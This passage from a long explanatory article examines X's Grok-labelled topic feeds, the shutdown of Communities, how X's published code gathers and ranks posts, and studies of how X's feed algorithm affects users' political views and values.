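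The overview lists a dozen filters that remove posts from For You, including one for muted keywords, but none for Snooze Topics. X may apply the snooze at another stage or may have left that filter off the list.

X has also withheld the instructions that Grox gives to Grok, according to *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the code as it stood in August. Those instructions define the topics. Grok would label the chef's post as real estate if instructed to name the main subject, but might add food and design if instructed to list every subject the post touches on. The overview also doesn't explain how Grox handles speech. If the chef had said all this in a video without a caption, the software would have needed a transcript.

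If Grok does analyse every post, it has to process 350 million a day, or about 4,000 a second. A label doesn't depend on who is reading, so X has to work it out only once per post, however many people have pinned the topic. Asking about each of 75 topics separately would still take about 26 billion answers a day, so X probably gets all of a post's labels at once.

### Why niche topics are harder

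A labeller that is right about 99% of posts can still produce a feed that is mostly off topic. In an invented example, 10,000 of 1,000,000 posts (1%) concern a niche topic. The labeller finds 95% of those, which gives the feed 9,500 on-topic posts. It also wrongly tags 1% of the other 990,000, which adds 9,900 off-topic posts and leaves only 49% of the feed on topic.

In general, if *p* is the share of posts on the topic, *r* the share of those that the labeller finds and *f* the share of other posts that it wrongly tags, then

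share of the feed on topic = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

When *p* is small, almost every post is off topic and could be tagged wrongly, so *f* matters far more than *r*. The table keeps *r* at 95% and *f* at 1% and changes only how common the topic is. The last column gives the value of *f* at which 95% of the posts in the feed would be on topic.

| Share of all posts on the topic | Right posts in the feed | Wrong posts in the feed | Share of the feed on topic | Wrong-tag rate needed for 95% |
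|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 190,000 | 8,000 | 96% | 1.25% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% | 0.005% |

A labeller that produces a good sports feed would therefore produce a poor robotics feed if robotics posts are rare enough. To produce a good feed for a topic that makes up one post in a thousand, it could wrongly tag only about one unrelated post in 20,000.

X can avoid this problem because a feed doesn't need every post on its topic. Even a 1% topic produces 3.5 million posts a day on X, more than anyone will read, so X can set the labeller to accept only high-confidence matches. If a stricter labeller finds 60% of the on-topic posts and wrongly tags only 0.01% of the others, the feed in the example gets 6,000 on-topic posts and 99 off-topic ones, so 98% of its posts are on topic.

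The people who wrote the missing 4,000 posts lose out. The labeller is most confident about posts that state their subject outright, which a keyword filter could often have found anyway. It is more likely to drop slang, jokes, posts in languages it handles poorly and unusual posts like the chef's. Making the labeller stricter therefore reduces what X gains from having Grok read the posts.

Ranking can make the remaining off-topic posts less or more prominent. If the person who pinned robotics tends to ignore a certain kind of off-topic post, the software can learn to rank it lower. But a very popular joke that Grok has mistaken for a post about robots could appear at the top, because many people who like robots would also like the joke.

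Snooze Topics reverses which kind of error the user notices. If 300 of the next 1,000 posts in someone's For You feed are about politics, the original error rates imply that the snooze would remove 285 of them and miss 15. It would also remove 7 posts about other topics. The user would notice the 15 political posts still in the feed, but not that the 7 others were missing.

X has not published error rates for any topic, so outsiders can't tell which row of the table a given feed resembles. Users could get a rough idea by pinning a topic and counting the off-topic posts among the first 100. Because each user's feed is personalised, a fair test would need many accounts with different habits.

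### Early reactions

Most of the press coverage in April repeated Bier's announcement, and the public reactions are little help in judging how well the sorting works. Under the MacRumors article, the most popular comment was from someone who refused to call the network X, and the next was from someone who wanted a new owner. One reader who did address the idea called For You "pointless" and preferred recent posts from followed accounts with no algorithm choosing them, so a better topic feed would not help that reader.

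Biswas had the opposite worry, that the feeds would work well. Biswas asked how much of a person's perspective is still their own if AI decides every day what deserves their attention. The same question applies to For You, which picks both the subjects and the posts. With a pinned topic, the user at least picks the subject, but Grok and the ranking model still select the posts, and any political slant in that selection would carry over to the feed.

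### The end of Communities

Communities were public groups on X with their own administrators, rules and members. X had been winding them down since at least early April, when users found they could no longer create new ones. Bier then announced that X would close them on 6 May, but moved the date to 30 May after a backlash, according to Roboin Blog's *X Communities to be discontinued in May* (2026).

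X decided to shut down Communities partly because of low use and partly because of spam. Bier wrote that fewer than 0.4% of users used Communities, yet they "contributed to 80% of spam reports, financial scams, and malware on X". They also took up half of the team's time in some weeks, according to Engadget's *X is shutting down its Communities feature* (2026). Bier said the busiest groups were mostly recruiting viewers for Kick, a livestreaming site, or organising people who earn money by posting short clips. Nobody outside X can check these figures. If they are right, spammers may account for much of the growth that X reported in March 2024, when time spent in Communities was up 600% in a year.

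The feature X was closing for lack of users had an audience of about 2.2 million people, or 0.4% of X's users. X offered Custom Timelines as part of its continuing investment in niche communities, but at first only Premium and Premium+ subscribers on iOS could use them. X had about 4.4 million Premium and Premium+ subscribers across all devices, so the potential audience for Custom Timelines at launch may not have been much bigger than the actual audience of the feature it was closing.

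Topic feeds also have no members, whereas people in a Community talked to one another and an administrator could turn away those who didn't belong. According to Roboin Blog, the feeds are better for discovering discussions than for the two-way contact that Communities had offered. The 75 or so topics also can't cover the subjects of all the Communities. For example, people who repair old typewriters could have had a Community, but they are unlikely to get a topic.

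For the social side, Bier pointed to group chats in XChat, X's messaging service. These held up to 350 people in April, and after the backlash he promised to raise the limit to 500 and then 1,000. Engadget noted that a live chat requires attention in a way that a separate feed doesn't. Former members who want both conversation and a feed to browse now need two features, and the people in their chat may not appear in their feed.

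### Topic feeds before April and elsewhere

Twitter had tried something similar to Custom Timelines twice before, though Bier called the feature one of X's biggest changes. In 2013 Twitter launched a feature with the same name, in which people picked the posts by hand. Twitter's *custom timelines in action* describes one that an actor in the television series *Scandal* made before an episode. In 2019 Twitter experimented with topic feeds that users could swipe between, which Social Media Today found "very similar" to the new ones. The main difference in the 2026 version is that Grok reads each post, which made it practical to fill many feeds without people choosing the posts or the accounts.

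Threads also has custom feeds, which users can fill with topics, specific people or both, according to Meta's *User Control*. Adding people partly solves the labelling problem, because a robotics fan can include an engineer whose posts the software keeps missing.

Bluesky, a smaller rival, gives users more freedom than X, which draws up the list of topics itself. Bluesky's app Attie lets people build a feed by typing what they want in ordinary language. *Bluesky leans into AI with Attie, an app for building custom feeds* treats the AI mainly as a way to let people who can't write code make their own feeds. The typewriter repairers could describe their feed to Attie, though the feed's quality would still depend on how well the software recognised the right posts.

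The larger networks also let users customize their feeds. In October 2026, Facebook began letting users steer their main feed and its short videos with written prompts, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Launches Prompt-Based Feed, Reels Customization* (2026). Carson's *Want more control over your YouTube homepage?* (2026) explains that YouTube's custom feeds let people search for what they want on their homepage.

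### Describing a feed to Grok

Musk promised in 2025 that people would be able to adjust their X feeds just by asking Grok, but X does not appear to have released this feature. In late June 2026, when a user suggested presets and sliders for the algorithm, Bier replied that X had "prototyped a million versions" of such controls and posted a video of one. In that prototype, according to Roboin Blog's *Musk and Bier say X needs to rethink its recommendation algorithm* (2026), the user types a request and Grok turns it into sliders for subjects such as AI, science and sports, each with a percentage that the user can change.

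The code X published in May lists a source of candidates called "prompts", but this is weak evidence of the missing feature. The name could just as easily refer to messages that X inserts into the feed, such as an invitation to try something new.

One of Bier's reasons for holding back was that people's preferences may not fit into switches and sliders. The request in the prototype's demonstration, "More funny content, less politics", illustrates this. X can turn down politics because it is a subject, but a post on any subject can be funny, so a slider for science or sports doesn't help find funny posts. Grox could in principle label posts as funny, but people disagree about humour far more than about whether a post concerns real estate.

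Bier also doubted whether X could turn even a perfectly expressed preference into a matching feed. If someone asks for 30% science, X needs accurate labels, enough good science posts that day and a rule for cases where the post they would enjoy most is political.

Social Media Today had raised a different doubt when Musk made the promise, suggesting that few people would bother. TikTok learns what its users like from how long they watch, and people are used to not having to ask. Bier's description of the April functions partly supports this view. According to Roboin Blog, he said that Custom Timelines and Snooze Topics help "power users", the small group who use an app heavily and like to adjust it.

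Bier's last open question was whether X should override people's choices in an emergency. Someone who has asked for no news or politics might still want to know about a nearby earthquake or a terrorist attack. Snooze Topics already raises this problem on a smaller scale, since a person who snoozes politics in the morning could miss news of an attack that evening.

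## How X's published code finds and ranks posts

A topic label makes a post eligible for a feed, but X still has to find the post among millions of others and decide how high to place it. Most of what outsiders know about this process comes from the published code for the For You feed.

X released the first version of the current code on 20 January 2026. According to PPC Land (2026), Musk had promised updates every four weeks, with notes explaining the changes. The next major update came almost four months later, on 15 May. A much fuller release followed on 13 August, and X was still changing the code in December.

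### One request, step by step

When someone opens X, a program called Home Mixer builds their feed, following the order of steps in X's overview of the May code.

| Step | What the software does |
|---|---|
| Load the user | Fetches her recent likes, replies and other actions, and the accounts she follows |
| Gather candidates | Thunder supplies posts from accounts she follows; Phoenix finds posts from the rest of X |
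| Add details | Looks up facts such as each post's author and the length of any video |
| Filter | Removes duplicates, old posts, her own posts, muted words and blocked accounts |
| Score | Phoenix predicts how she will react to each post, and the code turns the predictions into one score |
| Select | Keeps the posts with the highest scores |
| Check again | Removes deleted posts, spam and gore |
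| Insert ads | Places ads between the remaining posts |

Thunder keeps recent posts from all users in memory, so it can find posts from the accounts the cyclist follows in less than a millisecond. In the August code, X gathers a few thousand candidates, selects 50 and shows 35, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the code. The 15 spare posts replace any that the final checks remove.

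Those checks are stricter for strangers' posts, because 26 of them don't apply when the cyclist follows the author. Some of the 26 are spam detectors that X has tuned to catch as much as possible, even though this causes more false alarms. A wrongly flagged post may therefore reach only the author's followers, which the author could easily mistake for a secret ban.

X also tries not to show the same post twice. According to Bessi's *xAI* (2026), a close reading of the May code, X keeps a compressed record, called a Bloom filter, of the posts each user has seen. The filter saves memory but sometimes wrongly matches a post the user has never seen, so the cyclist will occasionally miss a new post.

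### How Phoenix finds posts by strangers

X can't run its full ranking model on 350 million new posts a day for every user. Phoenix therefore starts with a search that needs less computation and uses two neural networks, called towers. The user tower turns the cyclist's history into a list of numbers, and the candidate tower turns each post into a list of the same length. Training adjusts both networks so that a user's list resembles those of posts the user is likely to engage with.

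To compare two lists, Phoenix multiplies the first number in one by the first in the other, does the same for each later pair, and adds the results. This sum is the dot product. With invented lists of only two numbers, and the cyclist at (0.8, 0.6), the search would look like this:

| Post | List | Dot product with the cyclist's list |
|---|---|---|
| A mountain road | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96 |
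| A train timetable | (1, 0) | 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.80 |
| A lipstick review | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0 |

Phoenix would pass the mountain road to the ranking model first. Real lists of numbers are much longer. Even the miniature model X released in May uses 256 numbers per list, and each number doesn't have to stand for anything a person could name.

The search is fast because a post's list of numbers doesn't depend on who is looking, so X can calculate it once and compare it with millions of users. The miniature model checks every post in a small sample, but Bessi expects the live system to find close matches without checking every post.

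To build the lists, the published code puts each post's and author's ID number through simple formulas that point to rows in a large table of learned numbers. Unrelated IDs sometimes land on the same row, so the code looks up more than one row for each ID, since two IDs are unlikely to share them all. A new post's ID carries little information because nobody has reacted to the post yet, which is probably one reason X also has a special route for new posts by small accounts.

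### The topic route

The "Phoenix topics" source that X added in May sends Phoenix a list of topic identifiers and a setting for how to filter by them. According to Bessi, it runs either when a request specifies a topic or when a new user has topics on file but little history.

This is the most likely public explanation of how X fills a Custom Timeline. When the cyclist taps a pinned robotics feed, the app would send the identifier for robotics. Phoenix would then look for robotics posts that match her history, which would explain why two people who pin the same topic see different posts.

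The link is still an inference. Bessi interpreted the topic requests as coming from people opening a topic or a Community, and the same route could serve several parts of the app.

Topic requests also have their own setting for raising or lowering the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. This suggests that topic feeds mix those posts with posts from followed accounts. If a feed contained only posts from unfollowed accounts, the setting would multiply every score by the same number and leave the order unchanged.

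### How Phoenix predicts reactions

A second model then ranks the candidates from Thunder and Phoenix's search together. It is a transformer, the type of neural network used in most language models, and it processes each input item using information from other items. In the code X released in May, the input has one item for the user, up to 128 for the user's past actions and up to 32 for candidate posts.

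X's ranking model makes predictions about each candidate post using the user's history but not the other candidates. For a cyclist, a post showing a mountain road therefore gets the same predictions regardless of which other posts are being ranked.

The rule also lets X reuse predictions. In the August code, X stores up to 750 scored posts for three minutes. If the cyclist refreshes her feed within that time, X may build it from the stored posts without running the search or the model again, and the new feed can look much like the old one.

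For each post, the model estimates the probability of many reactions, from liking it to blocking its author. The January documentation listed 15 reactions, and Bessi counted 22 in the May code.

### From predictions to a score

The code multiplies each probability by a weight, a number that represents how much X values or dislikes that reaction, and adds the results:

score = Σ weight × P(action).

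Suppose the weights are 1 for a like, 2 for a reply and −10 for a report. Post A is the mountain road and post B is an argument about helmet laws, which the cyclist is more likely to answer but also more likely to report. Post B's score is

1 × 0.06 + 2 × 0.06 − 10 × 0.004 = 0.14.

| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | P(report) | Score with report at −10 | Score with report at −20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
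| A, mountain road | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| B, helmet laws | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.004 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

The argument narrowly wins. If X doubles the penalty for reports, the mountain road wins, although neither the posts nor the predictions have changed.

In August X published the weights it uses. A like was worth 0.5, a reply 5, copying a post's link 20 and a report −234. With these weights, both posts in the example would score below zero, which suggests that the model usually predicts far fewer reports than one in a thousand. If the probability of a report were a hundred times smaller for each post, A would score 0.15 and B 0.32, so B, the argument, would rank well above A despite the large penalty for reports.

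*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the ranking formula uses the chance that a particular viewer will report a post, and doesn't count the reports or likes the post has already received. Many people divided the weight for a report, 234, by the weight for a like, 0.5, and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are rare, so they need a large weight to affect the score at all. If a group reports a post together, the score doesn't drop by 234 points for each report, though the reports could still affect moderation or the model's later training.

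The August code then multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75, and does the same to replies and reposts from accounts the user follows. An author's second post in the feed keeps 62.5% of its score, the third keeps about 44%, and later posts keep less, down to a minimum of 25%. Another step holds back posts that resemble ones already chosen. Candidates can therefore affect one another's final places, even though they can't affect one another's predictions.

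### The ranker and the chatbot

X describes its ranking model as "Grok-based". X adapted the model's code from Grok-1, a language model whose code xAI had made public. The two models share an architecture, meaning the arrangement of the network's parts, but the ranker predicts what users will do rather than judging which posts are best, and it can't hold a conversation.

According to Bessi, the ranker uses users' past actions and the numbers attached to IDs, but has no information about a post's subject. The Grok language model reads posts in a separate service, Grox. If the cyclist tells the chatbot that she is tired of helmet arguments, nothing in the published ranking code suggests that her feed will change. Tapping "not interested" on one of those posts is much more likely to change it.

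### The claim about hand-engineered features

X claims in its overview that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" from the system. A feature is a piece of information given to a model. Engineers used to design many features by hand, such as an author's average number of likes. A heuristic is a rule of thumb.

The claim is partly fair. Phoenix can learn from behaviour that people who like bicycle photos may enjoy mountain roads, so nobody at X had to write a rule for it.

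But Bessi found that engineers still set all 22 weights in the May formula by hand. People at X decide, for example, whether a reply should count ten times as much as a like. A weight isn't strictly a feature, since it is applied after the model makes its predictions, and X's overview openly describes the weighted sum. The weights therefore don't disprove the sentence, but they contradict the impression that AI alone decides what a good feed is.

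The weight for "not interested" was −43.2 in August, −47.52 in late September and −52.272 in mid-October, according to Mick in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. Each change made the weight exactly 10% more negative, so the values look much more like ones an engineer chose than ones learned from data.

Some inputs contradict the claim more directly. The May code sorts posts by age into one-hour groups, up to 80 hours, and gives the model each post's group. Someone had to choose that feature and its limits. Bessi also points to software that estimates how much the accounts followed by the user and an author overlap, and calls such additions "feature engineering in disguise". This example is weaker, because fetching the estimate doesn't prove that the ranker uses it.

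Because the weights are set by hand, X can lower the value of replies in an afternoon without retraining Phoenix, and outsiders can read the number and argue about it. In May X was testing a system that replaces the weighted sum with a learned score. If that became the default, the claim would be closer to the truth, but outsiders could learn less about ranking from the published code.

### Where the ads go

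In January, Musk promised to publish the code that recommends ads, but PPC Land found none of it in that month's release. The May update added the code that places ads in the feed. The ads come from a separate system, probably an auction, and are not ranked by Phoenix. Bessi did not find that system in the public code.

X rates ordinary posts by how risky they are for advertisers. One version of the placement code forbids an ad directly above or below a post rated medium risk. If five consecutive posts are rated low, low, medium, low and low, only the first and last of the four gaps between them can hold an ad.

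A post that quotes another gets the worse of the two posts' ratings, so a harmless comment on a violent post counts as risky. Advertisers can also avoid particular accounts and words.

The second version rearranges the feed to put each ad between two low-risk posts and moves riskier posts elsewhere. Ads can't share these low-risk posts, so a feed with 12 of them can hold at most six ads. This version was the default by August, so X could reorder people's posts after ranking them, for the advertisers' benefit.

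It is unclear whether topic feeds carry ads. The published code places ads in For You, and Bessi's account of the topic route doesn't mention ads. In its Premium terms, X promises fewer ads in For You and Following but doesn't mention Custom Timelines. This could mean that topic feeds have no ads or that the reduction doesn't apply to them.

### What outsiders still cannot check

In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called the early code a "redacted" version of X's algorithm. Thickstun was concerned that such releases create a pretense of transparency by suggesting that someone could use them for an audit. X has since filled some of the gaps.

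| Part | January | May | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the scoring formula | Missing | Missing | Published |
| Trained Phoenix model | Missing | Miniature version only | No full-size version reported |
| Training data | Missing | Missing | No release reported |
| Code for placing ads | Missing | Published | Published |

In *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, Antipov (2026) considers the August release far more substantial than the earlier ones, partly because it includes the working weights and the code that filters posts.

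The full model matters more than the weights for an audit. The cyclist can now look up the penalty for a predicted report, but she can't find out whether Phoenix gives her post a one in a thousand or a one in a million chance of being reported. Researchers can't test whether the live model predicts more replies for one kind of post than another. The two-layer miniature model shows how the calculation works but not what the live model would predict.

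X doesn't run a single version of Phoenix for all users. Bessi found settings that send users to different experimental versions, and a separate version for people with little history.

X offers users a partial check. According to Pensler in *Auf GitHub*, the August release added an "Under the Hood" page where people who have posted at least ten times in the past month can get a file showing how the ranking system affected their posts and account. Unnamed researchers also saw the code before its release. X's Keith Coleman said the aim was to let people audit and criticise the code.

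Outsiders still have to trust that the published code is the code X runs. In July Musk promised that X would publish its entire codebase after a security review and invite third parties to confirm that the live system matches it. Hutchinson (2026) notes in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* that Musk's earlier offers of transparency had fallen short. X has not yet kept the July promise in full, because none of the three April functions has a public project.

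### Changes since June

In late June Musk and Bier said X needed to rethink its recommendation algorithm, as Roboin Blog reported. Bier announced the first change on 13 July, a "small tweak" to show people's posts more often to their mutuals (accounts that follow each other). X had noticed that information about mutuals was "missing from the algo", Bier wrote in a post reproduced in Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026). Without it, friends appeared less often in people's replies, which felt like a "battleground" full of strangers.

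In the August code, the boost raises the weight of a predicted reply from 5 to 20 when a mutual writes an original post. If the cyclist has a 6% chance of answering a friend's post, the predicted reply adds 1.2 points to its score instead of 0.3. The boost adds almost nothing for a friend whose posts she likes but never answers.

In *Twitter Thoughts For You*, thezvi reports that followed accounts supplied 37% of the first 300 items in one user's feed, up from 27% in an earlier count. The increase of 30 posts is probably too large to be chance. But this is only one account, and the count covers everyone the user follows, while the boost applies only to those who follow back.

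In October Musk announced two further changes, intended to make X rely less on likes, reposts and replies, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*. The weights don't show a simple move away from likes, since the weight of a like rose from 0.5 in August to 0.708 in early December. The penalty for "not interested" grew more slowly, to −55.72, so it fell from about 86 times the value of a like to 79 times. X may have made the October changes in Phoenix itself or in the search for candidates, and the weights wouldn't reflect either.

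The early December release changed 211 files, according to Mick, an X user who reads each release with the help of Anthropic's AI, Claude. The release connects the ranking system to labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. According to X's description, predicted replies won't count for a post with the reply label. If the helmet argument had this label, its score in the first example would fall from 0.14 to 0.02. Mick couldn't confirm that the rule was active, because the last switch isn't in the public code, but expects it is.

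In the same release, X limited its trials of new posts to people who read the post's language. In these trials, X lifts some new posts by smaller accounts to around 16th place in strangers' feeds. The trials were for authors with fewer than 1,000 followers in August, and by December the limit was 50,000. The trials can no longer bring a little-known Japanese artist's drawing to Americans who don't read Japanese, even though X could translate the post. The drawing can still reach them if Phoenix's ordinary search picks it up.

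## What is known about the effects of X's feeds

The published code shows how X ranks posts, but not how the ranking affects readers. Researchers have studied those effects by assigning users to different feeds or rearranging their feeds with browser extensions. The main studies used data from 2023 to early 2025, so they did not test X's current Grok-based ranker or Custom Timelines.

### The experiment on political opinions

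In the summer of 2023, researchers paid nearly 5,000 active X users in the United States to stick to one feed for seven weeks. They randomly assigned each person to For You or the chronological Following feed. Working without X's help, they surveyed participants before and after and used a browser extension to collect posts from their feeds. Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *Nature* as "The political effects of X's feed algorithm".

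Some participants used Following before the study and others used For You, so the researchers could test the effects of turning the algorithm on and off. Among the original Following users, those who switched to For You became more conservative on several issues than those who stayed. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and they expressed more pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine.

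In *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?*, Costa puts the shift at about 0.1 standard deviations on several measures. If opinions follow a bell curve, that would move someone from the middle to about the 54th percentile. The algorithm didn't make people more likely to call themselves Republicans or to dislike the other party. Ramón Salaverría, a journalism professor quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), notes that liberals moved relatively little, while conservatives and independents moved further right.

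Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Widmer told PsyPost (2026) that this asymmetry was the most striking finding. The researchers explain it by whom people followed. They analysed more than 260,000 posts and found that For You promoted conservative posts and political activists, and showed fewer posts from traditional news outlets. People on For You began to follow the conservative activists. If they then go back to Following, they still see those activists' posts, because Following shows posts from every account they follow.

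The explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test the whole sequence on the same people. Those who moved to For You stayed there until the end, while those who moved to Following had been using For You before the study began. The claim that the shift lasts after people go back therefore combines evidence from two groups. The feed people used before the study also wasn't randomly assigned, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, raises this point in Science Media Centre Spain and suggests that personality could affect both which feed people choose and how they respond to a new one.

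The result helps to explain why a large study with Meta during the 2020 election found that turning off Facebook's algorithm had no measurable effect on political attitudes. If feed algorithms influence people by leading them to follow certain accounts, that influence would continue after the algorithm is turned off, because people would still follow those accounts. The study's finding would then not be evidence that feed algorithms have little political influence, as many people took it to be.

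### Applying the result to today's feed

CGTN's *EU investigates Grok and X's recommender systems* (2026) reports that on 26 January 2026 the European Commission referred to X's "recently announced switch to a Grok-based recommender system". The Nature experiment had ended more than two years earlier, so its percentages are not estimates of what For You does now. They also apply only to users in the United States.

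What made the effect last could still apply, because X's current system favours posts from accounts a user follows over posts from other accounts. An activist whom someone followed in 2023 may therefore still have an advantage in that person's feed.

The political direction is harder to predict. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, argues that the algorithm promoted whatever was engaging, which happened to be more conservative in that time and place. On this view, the same software could push users to the left in a country where left-wing posts get the most reactions. Gregor Wiedemann, in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, expects the new ranker to favour right-wing content even if nobody programs it to, because it learns from engagement and angry posts get a lot of it. He was commenting on the January code and had not measured anyone's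 feed. Researchers could settle the question for American users by repeating the 2023 experiment, which wouldn't require X's permission.

### Feeds that disagree with their users

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied whether For You promotes posts that fit what its users say they care about. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, they recruited 715 active American users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants filled in a survey about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and pleasure. A browser extension then collected posts from their For You and Following feeds, and a language model identified the values each post expressed.

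The researchers looked only at posts from accounts the participants followed. They worked out which values made such a post more likely to appear in For You, and compared that ranking of values with each person's own. Their measure, Spearman's rank correlation, runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones. For *n* values whose positions in the two rankings differ by *d*, it is

1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

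Suppose a user ranks four values in the order caring, tradition, security, pleasure. If the algorithm promotes tradition most, then security, pleasure and finally caring, the positions differ by 3 for caring and by 1 for each of the others. The correlation is 1 − 72/60, or −0.2, even though the algorithm has only moved caring from first place to last and kept the other three values in her order.

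The study found an average of −0.15. For You tended to promote posts about obeying rules, security and tradition, and to hold back posts about caring for others and protecting nature. The table compares several results with users' stated values.

| Compared with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts by accounts they follow | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Posts the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
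| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

The negative figures in the second row mean that the algorithm favoured posts that suited its users' values less than the others it could choose from. Those posts mostly suited users' values, so the figures don't mean that For You as a whole opposed those values. For Republicans the mismatch was tiny, and a repeat of the study found a slight match instead (0.04). For Democrats the repeat again found a mismatch (−0.20).

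Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are the cause. People mostly like and repost things they agree with, but they reply to things that annoy them too, and X gave predicted replies up to 27 times the weight of predicted likes in code published in 2023. A Democrat who argues with a post about border security may therefore get more posts like it. This explanation is the weakest part of the study. Replies made up only 6.8% of participants' reactions, and the researchers had value labels for just 961 reactions, from 149 people. If the same percentage applies to those, the finding about replies rests on about 65 reactions. The researchers note that the mechanism has yet to be tested in an experiment.

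Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the university's article on the study, overstates the study's findings. It reports that users are more likely to engage with posts they disagree with, but the paper found this pattern only for Democrats' replies, and only weakly. It also claims that the feed drifts further from users' values as the algorithm gets better at reading their behaviour. The study can't show this because it didn't compare better and worse versions of the algorithm.

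*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), an earlier audit of Twitter, found that users only slightly preferred the posts the algorithm chose to those in a chronological feed. They were less likely to prefer the political posts it chose, which tended to be angrier.

Bier, by then X's former head of product, responded to the Stanford-led study in August. He agreed that predicted replies had been the biggest cause of "ragebait" but said X had fixed this in July with a "15x boost" for friends' posts and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). He gave no data for that fall. In the published code, the weight of predicted replies to friends' posts rose from 5 to 20, which adds 15 but only quadruples the weight. A stranger's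 infuriating post keeps the same score as before, so the change works only if friends have posted enough to push that post down.

### Experiments that rearranged the feed

Other researchers have reordered people's feeds themselves. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a ten-day experiment on X with 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans before the 2024 election. A language model checked political posts for eight signs of hostility, such as support for political violence or hatred of the other party, and posts with at least four counted as hostile. After three days of normal use, a browser extension moved hostile posts down some participants' For You feeds and added more hostile posts to other participants' feeds.

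Participants who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Both effects were small and only just statistically significant, but the fact that they went in opposite directions suggests that exposure to hostile posts mattered. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few were probably just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

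In the Nature experiment, turning on For You didn't make people dislike the other party more. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the result from Piccardi and colleagues, who changed only the hostility in the feed. The Nature experiment compared two whole feeds, and Following has hostile posts too, from accounts people chose.

In the largest experiment, which lasted six months, Stray, Baker and colleagues (*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, 2026) assigned 9,386 Americans either to the normal feeds on X, Facebook and Reddit or to one of five alternatives. One alternative promoted posts with compassion or reasoning and demoted insults and outrage. Another added news from 95 credible outlets. Together, the five narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other by 1.5 degrees. That result combines all three networks, so the effect on X alone is unknown.

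With the changes, people spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit, but time on X rose by 0.32 minutes, or about 19 seconds, a day. X's ranking at the time was therefore probably not the one that held people's attention best. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on social media, mainly because of the feed with added news and one that showed posts challenging political stereotypes.

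### What choosing a topic could change

Supporters of topic feeds can point out that pinning a topic, such as gardening, shows what a user wants more clearly than replying to a post does. An angry reply to a post about border security could come from a user who wants more posts like it or from one who doesn't.

A gardening feed could also reduce how much politics people see. Participants in the ten-day experiment saw an average of 158 posts a day, of which about 17 were hostile by the researchers' definition. If they had done half their scrolling in a gardening feed with no such posts, they would have seen about 8. The experiment cut exposure by 91% and changed feelings by only two degrees, so halving exposure would probably have a smaller effect.

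The argument against is that users control little beyond the choice of topic. X draws up the list of topics, Grok sorts posts into them, and the ranking takes account of the user's past engagement. Someone who pins a political topic has chosen to see politics but can't choose whose political posts appear or how angry they are. They may also follow activists they find there, whose posts would then appear in their other feeds, as happened in 2023.

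Both arguments can be right, because choosing a subject and choosing among posts on that subject are different kinds of control. Custom Timelines let users choose only the subject. That may be enough for a gardener, but a person interested in immigration policy also needs to choose among the posts.

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) is a closer test of the second kind. It describes a system that asks users how much they care about each of the 19 values and ranks their feed accordingly. This could fill their feed with people who share their outlook, and Epstein told 404 Media that such "value echo chambers" were a "very scary and dark" prospect.

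These studies tested whether ranking matters, but not whether pinning a topic on X does. A good experiment would randomly assign people to see a robotics feed in X's usual order, the same posts with the newest first, or only For You. Comparing the first two groups would show what the ranking adds, and comparing the second and third would show the effect of the topic. X could run this experiment easily, but outsiders would struggle because they have relied on extensions for desktop browsers, and X launched Custom Timelines in its phone apps.

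### Whether Grok's slant could affect the labels

Grok's topic labels could give a feed a political slant even if the ranking were fair. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 posts discuss immigration, half in favour of more and half in favour of less. If Grok recognises 90% of the first group as being about immigration but only 70% of the second, the feed can draw on 450 posts from the first group and 350 from the second. The first group would then make up 56% of the posts available to every user who pinned the topic.

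Slant in the Grok chatbot's answers wouldn't prove that this is happening. Researchers usually test chatbots for political bias by asking for opinions or arguments, such as whether a country should admit more immigrants. Labelling a post only requires identifying whether it is about immigration, and a biased model can do that correctly for posts from both sides. X may also use a different version of Grok for labels, with different instructions.

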